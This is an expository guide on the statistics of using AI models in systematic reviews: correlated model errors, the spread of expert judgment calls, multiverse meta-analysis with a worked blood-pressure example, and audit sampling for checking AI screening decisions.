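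With the simplest prompts, the data from all six models gave a relationship in the right direction, and five of the six were significant. But the estimates were generally stronger than the 0.29 from the human data for the same papers. If the errors had been independent and balanced, the estimates should have fallen on both sides of that figure. The models also left out many records, so selective omission may explain part of the excess. Splitting the work into stages or among several agents did not reliably improve the results. In a few papers that the researchers checked by hand, the extra steps had lost context or carried early mistakes forward.

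The human data are another example of drift. The published result for all 100 papers was about 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the 90 papers that the researchers could match to their records. Leaving out ten papers may therefore have raised the estimate by more than a third, without any change in how people read the other 90.

### Why several models are worth fewer than they seem

A team might run several models on every trial and average their answers, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. The same formula shows how well this works, with models in place of trials and r as the correlation between their errors on the same items. Turned upside down, it gives the number of independent models that a panel is worth:

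effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

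People also share errors, but less than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth four to six independent ones, depending on the task. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

If averaging nine models on each trial worked equally well in the ten-trial review, it would reduce s from 0.10 to 0.07. Nine models with unrelated errors would reduce it to 0.03. This is only an illustration, because judging sentences is a different task from extracting trial results.

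Choosing more varied models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even so, a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

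The closest evidence to a real review comes from *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026), in which four models each extracted 22 facts from each of 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. Allowing for differences in wording, each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, all four would have been wrong on about 2 of the 1,994 items analyzed (0.18⁴ × 1,994), but all four gave the same wrong answer on 43.

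Some of those 43 items were probably just hard, so even models with nothing else in common would make mistakes on the same ones. The cause makes little difference to the review, because the wrong number enters the dataset either way. Unanimity was least informative for the most complex facts, which required the most interpretation. The four models agreed on only 21 answers for these facts, and 8 of those matched the experts' answer exactly.

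### How majority answers hide disagreement

An AI that always gives the majority answer produces the same pooled estimate on every run, however divided the experts are. Suppose each of the ten trials can be read two ways, 80% of experts would choose the higher reading, and the lower reading reduces the trial's effect by 0.25. The AI chooses the higher reading every time, so its pooled estimate is always 0.14.

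The experts' results could follow very different patterns:

- **Each choice is separate.** An expert takes the lower reading in two of the ten trials on average, so the experts' average result is 0.09. Only 11% of them (0.8¹⁰) get 0.14, and the rest get something lower.
- **Each expert follows one rule throughout.** Eighty per cent get 0.14, and the other 20% get −0.11, which reverses the direction of the effect.

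The AI's runs would look exactly the same in both cases, and they wouldn't show that its estimate is above the experts' average. Because the AI always takes the majority answer, the minority's choices don't affect its estimate. If those choices would all lower the effect, the AI will overestimate the effect that experts would find on average.

Asking the AI what percentage of experts would give each answer is more useful than counting its own answers over repeated runs. Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, using models from 2024 and 2025. On the items that divided people most, the AI's stated percentage was closer to the real split in 98% of comparisons than the share calculated from ten repeated answers. Models trained to reason towards a single correct answer did worse on these items than ordinary models in most comparisons.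 However, *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that models asked for a split often default to a few standard ones, such as 90/10 or 80/20.

Polling many models is another way to estimate the split, though an expensive one. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), the votes of 32 models matched the distribution of human answers about as closely as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would. On that evidence, a team that can ask five experts about a difficult judgment call should do so.

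Disagreement between models on a judgment call is still a useful warning that experts may well disagree too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Recent models agreed with three doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed more on the texts that the students had disagreed on. However, experts could also disagree on a call when all the models agree.

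### Simulating the experts' range

The variance formula handles one kind of choice at a time, but a simulation can handle screening, extraction and ratings together, including judgments that affect each other. JCGM (2008), guidance from an international committee on measurement, describes the general method in three stages: assign probabilities to the inputs, carry them through the calculation and summarise the results. The steps for a review are as follows.

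1. **List the judgment calls and their defensible answers.** Leave out plain mistakes, which the team should correct.
2. **Assign a probability to each answer.** This is the share of competent experts who would choose it, estimated from the review's own independent ratings, a small panel or, failing those, published disagreement rates.
3. **Decide which answers go together.** If experts would apply one rule to all the trials, draw that rule once per simulated review. If they would decide trial by trial, draw each answer separately.
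4. **Draw one answer for every call.** The result is one imaginary expert's review.
5. **Rebuild the dataset.** Remove the trials that this expert would exclude, and enter the numbers and ratings that the expert would choose for the others.
6. **Pool the trials again.** Record the estimate, its interval, the certainty grade and the conclusion that follows from them.
7. **Repeat steps 4 to 6 about 10,000 times.** The middle 95% of the estimates is the experts' range.
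8. **Compare the AI's result with that range.** Note also how often the simulated experts reached the AI's conclusion.

Rebuilding the dataset matters because one answer can change several later steps. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the outputs of three AI review systems and found that assigning a number to the wrong outcome, comparison or time point could change both the statistics and what the system assessed for risk of bias. These errors then carried through to the final report. A simulation that only adds up separate shifts would miss such knock-on effects.

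People are most likely to skip step 3. JCGM requires a joint distribution for inputs that are not independent, which specifies how they vary together. For the ten-trial review, an r of 1 means drawing one shift with a standard deviation of 0.10 and adding it to every trial, while an r of 0 means drawing a separate shift for each trial. An r of 0.5 means adding both a shift shared by all ten trials and a separate shift for each trial, all drawn with a standard deviation of 0.07.

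The next table shows the results for the ten-trial review if 40% of experts would exclude the trial with an effect of 0.45 and extraction choices shift the trials' effects as before. The shifts are assumed to follow a bell curve and to raise effects as often as they lower them.

| Correlation r | Middle 95% of experts' estimates | Experts who find a significant benefit | Experts whose estimate is below zero |
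|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 51% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.02 to 0.28 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | −0.07 to 0.32 | 50% | 11% |

These ranges estimate where another expert's result might fall, unlike the intervals in the earlier table, which estimate where the true effect might be. The ranges leave out sampling error because all the experts would be reviewing the same trials.

The original estimate was so close to the significance threshold that about half the experts would find a significant benefit whatever the correlation, r. The direction of the effect is much less likely to change, but r affects both how likely that is and whether the AI's result counts as unusual. If the AI's estimate is 0.22 and r is 0, fewer than 1 in 200 experts would get a result that high, and someone should look for the cause. If r is 0.5, about 1 in 9 would, so the result is unremarkable.

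*Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses* (Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues, 2011) applied a simpler version of this method to 19 real meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. The researchers extracted every result that each review's protocol allowed, then drew one result per trial at random, pooled them and repeated this 10,000 times. In the 18 meta-analyses where at least one trial offered a choice of results, the median gap between the smallest and largest pooled estimates was 0.40 standard deviations. In the walking review, that gap would be 6 mmHg, twice the review's effect.

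The gap of 0.40 is between the two most extreme of 10,000 results, so the range for most experts would be narrower. Tendal and colleagues also gave every eligible result the same chance, although experts may strongly prefer a familiar scale. But they drew each trial's result separately, which doesn't account for a reviewer applying the same rule to every trial. Separate draws rarely produce the lowest available result in every trial, but a reviewer who always takes the last reading could easily get those results if the benefit fades in all of them.

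### What the simulation cannot know

The largest gap in the evidence is the correlations, r in the drift formula, which measure whether one reviewer's choices move different trials in the same direction. Agreement rates don't show this, and most studies that measured disagreement at single steps did not record whether the same person leaned the same way from one trial to the next. Correlations between AI models' errors can't be used instead, because they measure whether different models fail on the same item.

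A team could measure the spread directly by having six experts each extract all ten trials and comparing their six pooled estimates. This would take a lot of work and still leave a wide margin of error. If the standard deviation of the six estimates were 0.07, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.04 to 0.17. That range extends from nearly as low as the figure for an r of 0 in the ten-trial review to well above the figure for an r of 1.

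Small panels also give rough probabilities. If five experts all choose the same answer, as many as 45% of experts could still prefer another one. A panel of five would include no one from a minority of that size about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Running 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000 makes the output look more precise but does not improve these inputs.

The simulation also can't include an answer that nobody listed. If the same AI lists the options and carries out the review, it may overlook the same alternatives both times. AI agents have made a narrower range of choices than human teams on some decisions. The experts' range reflects only their opinions, so an AI's result may fall outside it and still be right.

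Because r is uncertain, a team should report results for low, middle and high values and say whether the conclusion holds for all of them. In the ten-trial review, a pooled estimate of 0.24 or more would stay significant even if r were 1, after allowing for both sampling error and extraction choices. The actual estimate of 0.14 stays significant only if the extraction choices are almost completely unrelated.

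## Running a multiverse analysis of a review

In a multiverse analysis, the review team repeats the meta-analysis under every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on those choices. Each complete set of choices is called a specification. Unlike a simulation of drift, a multiverse analysis can start without an estimate of how many experts would give each answer.

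Researchers first used multiverse analysis on primary data. *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* (Voracek, Kossmeier and Tran, 2019) adapted it to reviews and separated two kinds of choice. "Which" choices determine what goes into the meta-analysis, such as an age limit or a rule for picking one reading out of several. "How" choices determine how the team combines the results, such as with a fixed-effect or random-effects model. Labeling each choice this way at the start helps because clinicians can judge most of the "which" choices, while the "how" choices usually need a statistician.

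### The procedure

1. **List the judgment calls.** Voracek and colleagues advise taking them from disputes in the field and from earlier meta-analyses on the question, because no standard list fits every review. The team can add any call on which its own reviewers disagreed.
2. **List the defensible answers to each call.** Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, suggest asking whether an analysis could get through peer review if it were the only one in the paper.
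3. **Remove invalid combinations.** Two answers can be reasonable separately but not together. A strict age limit and a strict risk-of-bias cut-off, for instance, may leave only one trial to pool. The team should record what it removed and why.
4. **Register the list before running anything.** Otherwise the team could quietly drop the specifications whose results it dislikes.
5. **Run every specification.** Free software can do this. If there are too many combinations, the team can run a sample of them.
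6. **Plot the results in order of size.** A specification curve shows each estimate as a dot, sorted from smallest to largest, with marks underneath for the choices that produced it.
7. **Find the call that moves the results most.** The simplest way is to average the estimates for each answer to a call and compare the averages. The team should also compare how often each answer leads to a significant result, because a different call may matter most there.

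Two defensible answers can address different questions. A blood pressure reading at twelve weeks shows what a walking programme achieves by the time it ends, while one at six months shows whether the benefit lasts. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that choices belong in the same multiverse only if researchers have good reason to treat them as interchangeable. If a guideline panel cares only about lasting benefit, the twelve-week readings don't belong in its multiverse. A team could defend either reading if the panel asked only whether the programmes lower blood pressure.

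### A grid of 24 specifications

Suppose the walking review's team has four open calls:

- **Eligibility:** include a trial if all its participants were at least 65, if at least 80% were, or if their average age was at least 65.
- **Outcome:** use the twelve-week reading or the last available one.
- **Risk of bias:** exclude only trials at high risk, or also exclude those with "some concerns".
- **Statistical model:** fixed-effect or random-effects.

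These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. The first three are "which" choices and the last is a "how" choice.

The strictest age rule admits nine trials. Five found reductions of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1 mmHg, one found no change, and three found increases of 1, 2 and 4 mmHg. The 80% rule adds the trial that recruited people from the age of 58, which found a reduction of 11 mmHg at twelve weeks and 7 at six months. The average-age rule adds two more trials, which found reductions of 6 and 5 mmHg at twelve weeks and 3 and 2 at six months. All 12 trials are the same size, and none is at high risk of bias. The five at low risk found reductions of 11, 6 and 4 mmHg, no change, and an increase of 1 mmHg.

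The table lists the results from the smallest reduction to the largest, as a specification curve would. Negative numbers in the intervals mean an increase in blood pressure.

| Reduction (mmHg) | Age rule | Reading | Bias cut-off | Trials | Fixed-effect interval | Random-effects interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | All 65+ | Either | Low risk only | 3 | −3.3 to 5.3 | −3.3 to 5.3 |
| 2.1 | All 65+ | Either | Exclude high risk | 9 | −0.4 to 4.6 | −0.7 to 5.0 |
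| 2.5 | 80% are 65+ | Last | Low risk only | 4 | −1.2 to 6.2 | −1.2 to 6.2 |
| 2.6 | Average 65+ | Last | Exclude high risk | 12 | 0.4 to 4.7 | 0.3 to 4.8 |
| 2.6 | 80% are 65+ | Last | Exclude high risk | 10 | 0.2 to 5.0 | −0.1 to 5.3 |
| 2.6 | Average 65+ | Last | Low risk only | 5 | −0.7 to 5.9 | −0.7 to 5.9 |
| 3.0 | 80% are 65+ | Twelve-week | Exclude high risk | 10 | 0.6 to 5.4 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
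| 3.4 | Average 65+ | Twelve-week | Exclude high risk | 12 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 0.8 to 6.0 |
| 3.5 | 80% are 65+ | Twelve-week | Low risk only | 4 | −0.2 to 7.2 | −1.8 to 8.8 |
| 4.0 | Average 65+ | Twelve-week | Low risk only | 5 | 0.7 to 7.3 | −0.2 to 8.2 |

All 24 estimates favour walking, and 20 reach a minimum worthwhile benefit of 2 mmHg, but only seven of the 24 (29%) are statistically significant. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but the published result of 3.0 mmHg is significant only with the fixed-effect model.

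The next table shows what each call contributes.

| Call | Answer | Average reduction (mmHg) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | All 65+ | 1.6 | 0 of 8 |
| | 80% are 65+ | 2.9 | 2 of 8 |
| | Average 65+ | 3.2 | 5 of 8 |
| Outcome | Twelve-week | 2.8 | 4 of 12 |
| | Last | 2.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Risk of bias | Exclude high risk | 2.6 | 6 of 12 |
| | Low risk only | 2.4 | 1 of 12 |
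| Model | Fixed-effect | 2.5 | 5 of 12 |
| | Random-effects | 2.5 | 2 of 12 |

The age rule moves the estimate most, so the team should discuss it first. The choice of statistical model doesn't move the estimate, because trials of equal size get equal weight in both models, but the random-effects intervals are often wider. The bias cut-off barely changes the average estimate but removes most of the significant results, mainly because it leaves so few trials. It also moves individual estimates in opposite directions, and these shifts partly cancel in the average. Keeping only low-risk trials lowers the estimate from 2.1 to 1.0 under the strictest age rule but raises it from 3.0 to 3.5 under the 80% rule with twelve-week readings.

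### Three published examples

In 2023, researchers published a multiverse analysis of 415 randomized trials of psychotherapy for depression, with 71,454 participants. They combined seven choices about which data to include, such as the type of therapy and the control group, with six statistical methods. After leaving out combinations with too few trials, they ran 4,281 meta-analyses.

The average effect was 0.56 standard deviations in favour of therapy. Individual estimates ranged from −0.66 to 2.51, but the middle half lay between 0.42 and 0.71, and the extreme ones mostly came from meta-analyses with few trials. The researchers counted any effect above 0.24 as clinically relevant. The estimate was above that threshold in 90% of the meta-analyses, and the whole confidence interval was above it in 68%.

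Some choices made therapy look more effective. The average effect was 0.66 in meta-analyses that compared therapy with a waiting list and 0.52 in those that compared it with usual care, probably because people on a waiting list get little or no help. Meta-analyses limited to trials at low risk of bias averaged 0.45, while those with a looser cut-off averaged 0.61.

The statistical method mattered even more. Three-level models, which allow for several results from the same trial, averaged 0.66, while PET-PEESE, which tries to correct for unpublished negative trials, averaged 0.18. PET-PEESE also produced 408 of the 688 meta-analyses whose intervals included zero, while the ordinary fixed-effect and random-effects models together produced ten. Voracek and colleagues cite a case study in which decisions about what to include caused more variation than the statistics did, so a team can't assume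 which kind of choice will matter more.

The full range overstates how far reviewers with one clear question would drift. Some of the 4,281 meta-analyses covered only students and others only adults in general, and a reviewer asking about one group would not accept an answer about the other. The researchers concluded that the debate over whether therapy works can now end. Their results support that conclusion much better than any particular effect size. Only 35% of the trials were at low risk of bias, and combining the same trials in thousands of ways doesn't remove a bias most of them share.

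*Digital mental health interventions for the treatment of depression* (Plessen, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2025), by a second team with the same lead author, reports 3,638 meta-analyses of 125 trials. The average effect was 0.43, and the middle 80% of estimates lay between 0.16 and 0.74. Waiting-list comparisons again gave larger effects, as did programmes where a person guided the user. Effects were smaller after 24 weeks and after correction for publication bias. Most of the meta-analyses found a significant benefit, but at least a tenth of the estimates fell below 0.24, the psychotherapy researchers' threshold for clinical relevance.

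In a contrasting case, Zeraatkar, Wang and Patel asked whether people who eat more unprocessed red meat die sooner, in *Interpreting the results of observational studies in the context of variation expected*. They took analytic choices from published studies and applied them in 1,208 ways to one American health survey with 10,661 participants, rather than pooling studies. Such choices include who is eligible, which model to use and which other factors to adjust for, as a commentary in The Hospitalist explains.

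Only 48 of the 1,208 analyses (4%) gave a significant result, with 40 linking red meat to fewer deaths and eight linking it to more. The median hazard ratio, which compares death rates, was 0.94 (1 means no difference), and the middle half of the results ran from 0.83 to 1.05. If red meat made no difference, about 5% of the analyses would be significant on average, so these results give little reason to believe in an effect in either direction. They don't rule out an effect, since a single survey may be too small to detect a modest one. But a researcher who had run just one of these analyses could have reported a significant link to either fewer deaths or more.

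### Why counting specifications can mislead

Saying that 29% of specifications are significant treats every specification as equally good. In *Many analyses*, the statistician Tim Morris points out that a multiverse usually includes any analysis that is neither invalid nor redundant. Some of these analyses rest on much less plausible assumptions than others. Morris doubts that researchers could ever agree on a score for plausibility, and suggests weighting each analysis by how likely researchers are to choose it.

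The choice of which specifications to list can also change the share that are significant, even if every analysis is sound. If the walking team had not thought of the average-age rule, 2 of its 16 specifications would be significant (13%). If it had left out the strictest rule instead, 7 of 16 would be significant (44%).

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a real dispute of this kind in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and found only a small association with well-being. Another team doubted some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

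Registering the list in advance prevents a team from adjusting it to suit the results, but the team can still start with a narrow list. Voracek and colleagues suggest drawing up the list with researchers who hold the opposing view. Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis*, give a tutorial on collecting choices from many researchers.

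Another objection is that some statistical methods estimate different quantities, so their results should differ. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raises it in *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), on his blog, Replication Index. PET-PEESE estimates the average effect across all studies, while p-uniform estimates it only for studies with significant positive results. Schimmack simulated studies whose true effects varied around an average of zero, and the true average among those with significant positive results was 0.49. The two methods could therefore give estimates of 0 and 0.49 for the same literature and both be right.

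*How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (Schimmack, 2026) makes a related argument about the gap between 0.18 and 0.72, the estimate from a conventional analysis of all the psychotherapy trials. PET-PEESE treats larger effects in smaller trials as a sign of publication bias, but small trials may really have larger effects, for instance because they offer more intensive therapy. Using another collection of depression trials, Schimmack kept only reasonably precise ones from Western countries and got an average effect of 0.50, with most true effects between about 0.24 and 0.76.

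That figure is more useful to a clinician than a range from −0.66 to 2.51. However, Schimmack also removed five trials with unusually large effects and every trial with a negative estimate. Removing the negative estimates raises the average, and another analyst might well have kept them. It is still good general advice to check whether a method's assumptions fit the data before including it, and to avoid combining methods used to answer different questions in one count.

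Finally, specifications overlap. In the walking grid, the strictest age rule admits nine trials, none of which reported a second reading, so four of the 24 specifications repeat four others. Removing the repeats raises the share of significant specifications from 29% to 35% (7 of 20). Other specifications share most of their trials, so a chance result in one trial can make many of them significant together.

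This overlap is one more reason not to read the share of significant specifications as a probability. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is most likely to be true. Short and colleagues recommend treating each result as a possible answer, however often it appears. Rohrer and colleagues value the multiverse mainly as a reminder that an analysis could have gone differently, and warn against taking it too seriously. A review team can probably use it most dependably to find the judgment calls that affect the result.

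### Testing all the specifications together

Newer methods deal with the overlap by testing the specifications as a group. Voracek and colleagues did this for a claim in psychology that the ratio of two fingers' lengths reflects a gene affecting the body's response to testosterone. An early study of 50 men had found a correlation of 0.29. Voracek's team ran 1,592 meta-analyses on data from up to 31 samples, then redrew the whole curve 1,000 times with every sample's result replaced by random noise around zero.

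For the right hand, 8.2% of the real meta-analyses found a significant positive correlation, which is not unusual even with no true effect. The average would then be about 2.5%, but when specifications share so much data, significant results tend to cluster, so the percentage can be well above average by chance. The real curve stayed within the range of the random ones throughout.

A test of the whole curve doesn't show which specifications a reader can rely on. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, developed a method that does, and Psicostat, a research group at the University of Padua, has adapted it to meta-analysis. It relies on the idea that if a treatment has no effect, each trial was as likely to err in one direction as in the other:

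1. The software flips the sign of a random selection of trials, so that a reduction of 11 mmHg might become an increase of 11.
2. It recalculates every specification with the same flips, which preserves the overlap between them.
3. It records the largest test statistic (a measure of how far a result is from zero, allowing for its uncertainty) among all the specifications.
4. After many repetitions, it counts a real result as significant only if its test statistic is larger than about 95% of those maximums.

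A researcher can then look at all the results, pick the most favourable one and still have only about a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect. The usual alternative, dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require a P value of about 0.002 for the walking grid. That is too strict because the 24 specifications are far from independent.

Psicostat tried the method on 124 of the psychotherapy trials, all in adults. Of 1,144 meta-analyses, 99.3% were significant before the correction and 90% after it. So the finding that therapy has some effect doesn't depend on picking a favorable specification. But Psicostat did not assess publication bias, which had made the largest difference in the original multiverse. The test also addresses only whether the effect is zero, and many readers will care more about whether it is 0.2 or 0.7.

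These tools are still developing. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends the sign-flipping approach to clustered data. Manente (2026) presented the version for meta-analysis, *Beyond Descriptive Multiverses*, at a conference as ongoing work. None of these tools measures how often experts would choose a specification, which a team needs to know to judge drift.

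### Weighting each choice by how often experts make it

Morris sees a practical difficulty with weighting analyses by researchers' choices. Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 possible analyses, and a many-analysts project can recruit tens of teams at best, so most analyses would have no team. A review team can avoid this problem by asking experts about each judgment call separately. For example, the walking grid has 24 specifications, but the team would need to ask about only nine answers.

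Suppose a panel of experts divides as follows:

| Call | Share of experts choosing each answer |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | All 65+ 40%, 80% are 65+ 50%, average 65+ 10% |
| Outcome | Twelve-week 80%, last 20% |
| Risk of bias | Exclude high risk 90%, low risk only 10% |
| Model | Fixed-effect 70%, random-effects 30% |

If the answers are independent, a specification's weight is the product of its shares. The published specification gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 25%. The combination of the strictest age rule, the last reading, low-risk trials only and a random-effects model gets 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.24%. A plain count gives both the same weight, although experts would choose the first about 100 times as often.

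Weighting the specifications turns the range of possible results into an estimate of how experts' results would vary. The unweighted estimates run from 1.0 to 4.0 mmHg. A third of the specifications give estimates below 2.1 or above 3.4 mmHg, but only 9% of experts would get a result outside those limits. The weighted average is 2.6 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A significant benefit would be found by 41% of experts, compared with 29% of specifications.

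This is the same calculation as the simulation of drift, done exactly instead of by random draws. It works when there are few judgment calls, each with a handful of possible answers. A review with dozens of disputed numbers has too many combinations to calculate, so it needs the simulation.

Now suppose the answers are not independent, and every expert who keeps only low-risk trials also chooses the strictest age rule. The share of experts who get 1.0 mmHg then rises from 4% to 10%, even though the totals for each question are unchanged. The team should therefore save each expert's full set of answers as well as the totals.

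Morris also notes that analysts differ in expertise, so a team has to decide whose choices count. Taking the shares from the methods sections of earlier reviews is easier than convening a panel, but it may give too much weight to a convention that reviewers copied from one another.

Reviewers can also use a weighted multiverse to judge an AI's result. Suppose an AI ran the walking review and reported a reduction of 1.0 mmHg because it applied the strictest age rule and kept only low-risk trials. Both choices are defensible, and the result lies within the multiverse, but by the panel's figures only 4% to 10% of experts would have reached it. The grid also shows which of the AI's decisions to question. Changing only the bias cut-off would raise the estimate to 2.1 mmHg, while changing only the age rule to 80% would raise it to 2.5 or 3.5 mmHg, depending on the reading the AI used.

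## Deciding which AI judgments to check, and correcting for errors

An AI can make thousands of judgments in a day, while experts may have time to check only a few hundred. They should start with the judgments most likely to change the conclusion. A simple priority score is the share of experts who would give a different answer from the AI's, multiplied by how far that answer would move the result. If some checks take much longer than others, the team can divide the score by the minutes each check needs.

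### Ranking the judgment calls

Suppose an AI ran the walking review, made the same choices as the published version, and reported a reduction of 3.0 mmHg. The table changes one of those choices at a time and uses the expert panel's shares from the weighted multiverse.

| Call | Experts who would answer differently | Average change in the estimate (mmHg) | Experts whose answer would remove significance |
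|---|---|---|---|
| Age rule | 50% | 0.40 | 40% |
| Blood pressure reading | 20% | 0.08 | 0% |
| Risk-of-bias cut-off | 10% | 0.05 | 10% |
| Statistical model | 30% | 0 | 30% |

For the age rule, 40% of experts would choose the strictest version, which lowers the estimate by 0.9 mmHg, and 10% would choose the average-age version, which raises it by 0.4 mmHg. The average size of the change is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.40 mmHg.

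The team should check the age rule first, whether the review's users care more about statistical significance or the size of the benefit. The next check should be the statistical model if they care about significance, even though it doesn't change the estimate, or the blood pressure reading if they care about size. For a guideline panel that wants a reduction of at least 2 mmHg, none of the four judgments would change the answer alone, but the strictest age rule and the stricter bias cut-off together would.

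The team should recalculate the scores after settling each judgment, because the effect of one judgment can depend on another. In the multiverse analysis, for instance, the effect of the bias cut-off depended on the age rule.

A review of ten trials uses about 40 extracted numbers, and people should check them all. Ranking what to check is more useful for screening, where the AI may have rejected thousands of records. A rejected trial's findings are unknown until someone reads it, but its abstract usually gives the number of participants. If the AI had wrongly rejected a trial with 248 people, four times the usual size, that trial would carry 29% of the weight once restored. If it had found no effect, the pooled reduction would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 mmHg. People should therefore recheck large rejected trials before small ones.

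### Settling rules before checking single items

One badly worded rule can cause hundreds of wrong answers because it affects every study it applies to. Correcting those answers one by one wastes time that the team could have spent fixing the wording.

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, studied why models and researchers disagreed in six software engineering reviews. For one review, the models had to pick out studies done "in the software industry" from 445 papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any abstract that claimed to be relevant to industry. Keeping every paper that either of two models accepted would have left 228, whereas the human judge kept 33. Another model made the opposite mistake by rejecting a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry. A sentence defining "software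 industry" might have prevented both mistakes.

In another of the reviews, a paper had to meet only one of two criteria, but the models sometimes required both and so wrongly excluded four relevant papers. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest asking the model about each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code. They also advise writing down what each key term covers and listing common near misses. Nobody has yet measured how much these steps help.

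Some evidence suggests that clearer wording improves agreement on study quality. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five language models apply a 21-item reporting checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. One item asked whether a paper plotted the results of every statistical model it tested. The language models tended to mark this item as met if they found one plot, while the human expert required all of them, so the language models and the expert agreed on it only about 10% of the time.

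The researchers split items that combined two questions, replaced vague terms and removed four items. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same studies. Some of that increase must come from removing difficult items, which a review team can't do if those items matter to its conclusion. The researchers also converted the old human ratings to the new checklist instead of collecting new ones.

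A team can do something similar before the main run by having two people and the AI judge the same few dozen records, including some difficult ones. The team then sorts the disagreements by cause and writes a rule for each. If the other reading of a rule was also defensible, that reading belongs in the multiverse analysis.

### What a clean random audit can show

Once the rules are settled, checking a random sample of the AI's judgments shows how often it is still wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make it less likely, so finding no errors in 300 checks puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit after n checks with no errors is about 3/n.

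In screening, even an error rate within this limit can mean that the AI missed most of the eligible studies. If it excluded 5,000 records, an error rate of 1% would mean 50 missed studies. If it had found only ten, it would have missed five out of every six and still have had a reasonable chance of passing the audit, though it may also have missed none.

Auditing more records reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If people check 1,000 records and find no missed studies, the AI could still have missed about 15. To be 95% sure of catching a single missed study, people would have to read 4,750 of the 5,000 records. Random audits are therefore useful for detecting a bad screening tool but can't show that a review is complete.

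If the audit finds errors, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for one error and 6.3/n for two. One missed study in 300 checks is consistent with as many as 79 missed studies among the 5,000. The team should also find out why the AI rejected that study and search the other rejections for the same problem. All these limits assume that the experts judge each record without deferring to the AI.

### Checking borderline records more heavily

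Most of the 5,000 rejected records will be obviously irrelevant, and the team will learn little from checking them. Suppose 500 are borderline and 4,500 are clear rejections, and the AI has missed 20 eligible studies, 18 of them among the borderline records. The last column of the table assumes that people find no errors among the clear rejections they check.

| Plan | Total checks | Missed studies found, on average | Studies that could remain among the clear rejections |
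|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 300 | 1 | Up to 50 |
| 250 borderline, 50 clear | 300 | 9 | Up to 270 |
| All 500 borderline, 300 clear | 800 | 18 | Up to 45 |

The second plan finds many more missed studies than the first for the same work, but teams can learn very little about the 4,500 clear rejections from 50 checks. The third plan works well both for finding missed studies and for assessing the clear rejections, and it still saves people from checking 4,200 records. Teams that can't do that much checking have to decide whether they mainly want to recover studies or to put an upper limit on how many they could have missed.

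Mäntylä and colleagues suggest finding borderline records by asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no, then checking the records nearest 0.5 first and working outwards. In their experience, models rarely give 0.5 but quite often give 0.3 or 0.7. Records with too little information also count as borderline. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, 602 of 1,484 records had no abstract, and people assessed records like these. Madeyski and colleagues recommend keeping any record that a model fails to classify until a person has looked at it.

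### Sending disagreements to people

Reviewers can also find doubtful cases by running the AI several times, or using several models, and having people decide wherever the answers differ. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 94 records. Reading those records would have added 14 or 15 eligible ones to what either run had found alone, but it would not have recovered the 40 eligible records that both runs rejected.

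The true number could be higher. People read the full text of a record only if at least one of the screeners used to select papers had kept it. All of those screeners rejected another 209 records, so nobody knows how many of those were eligible.

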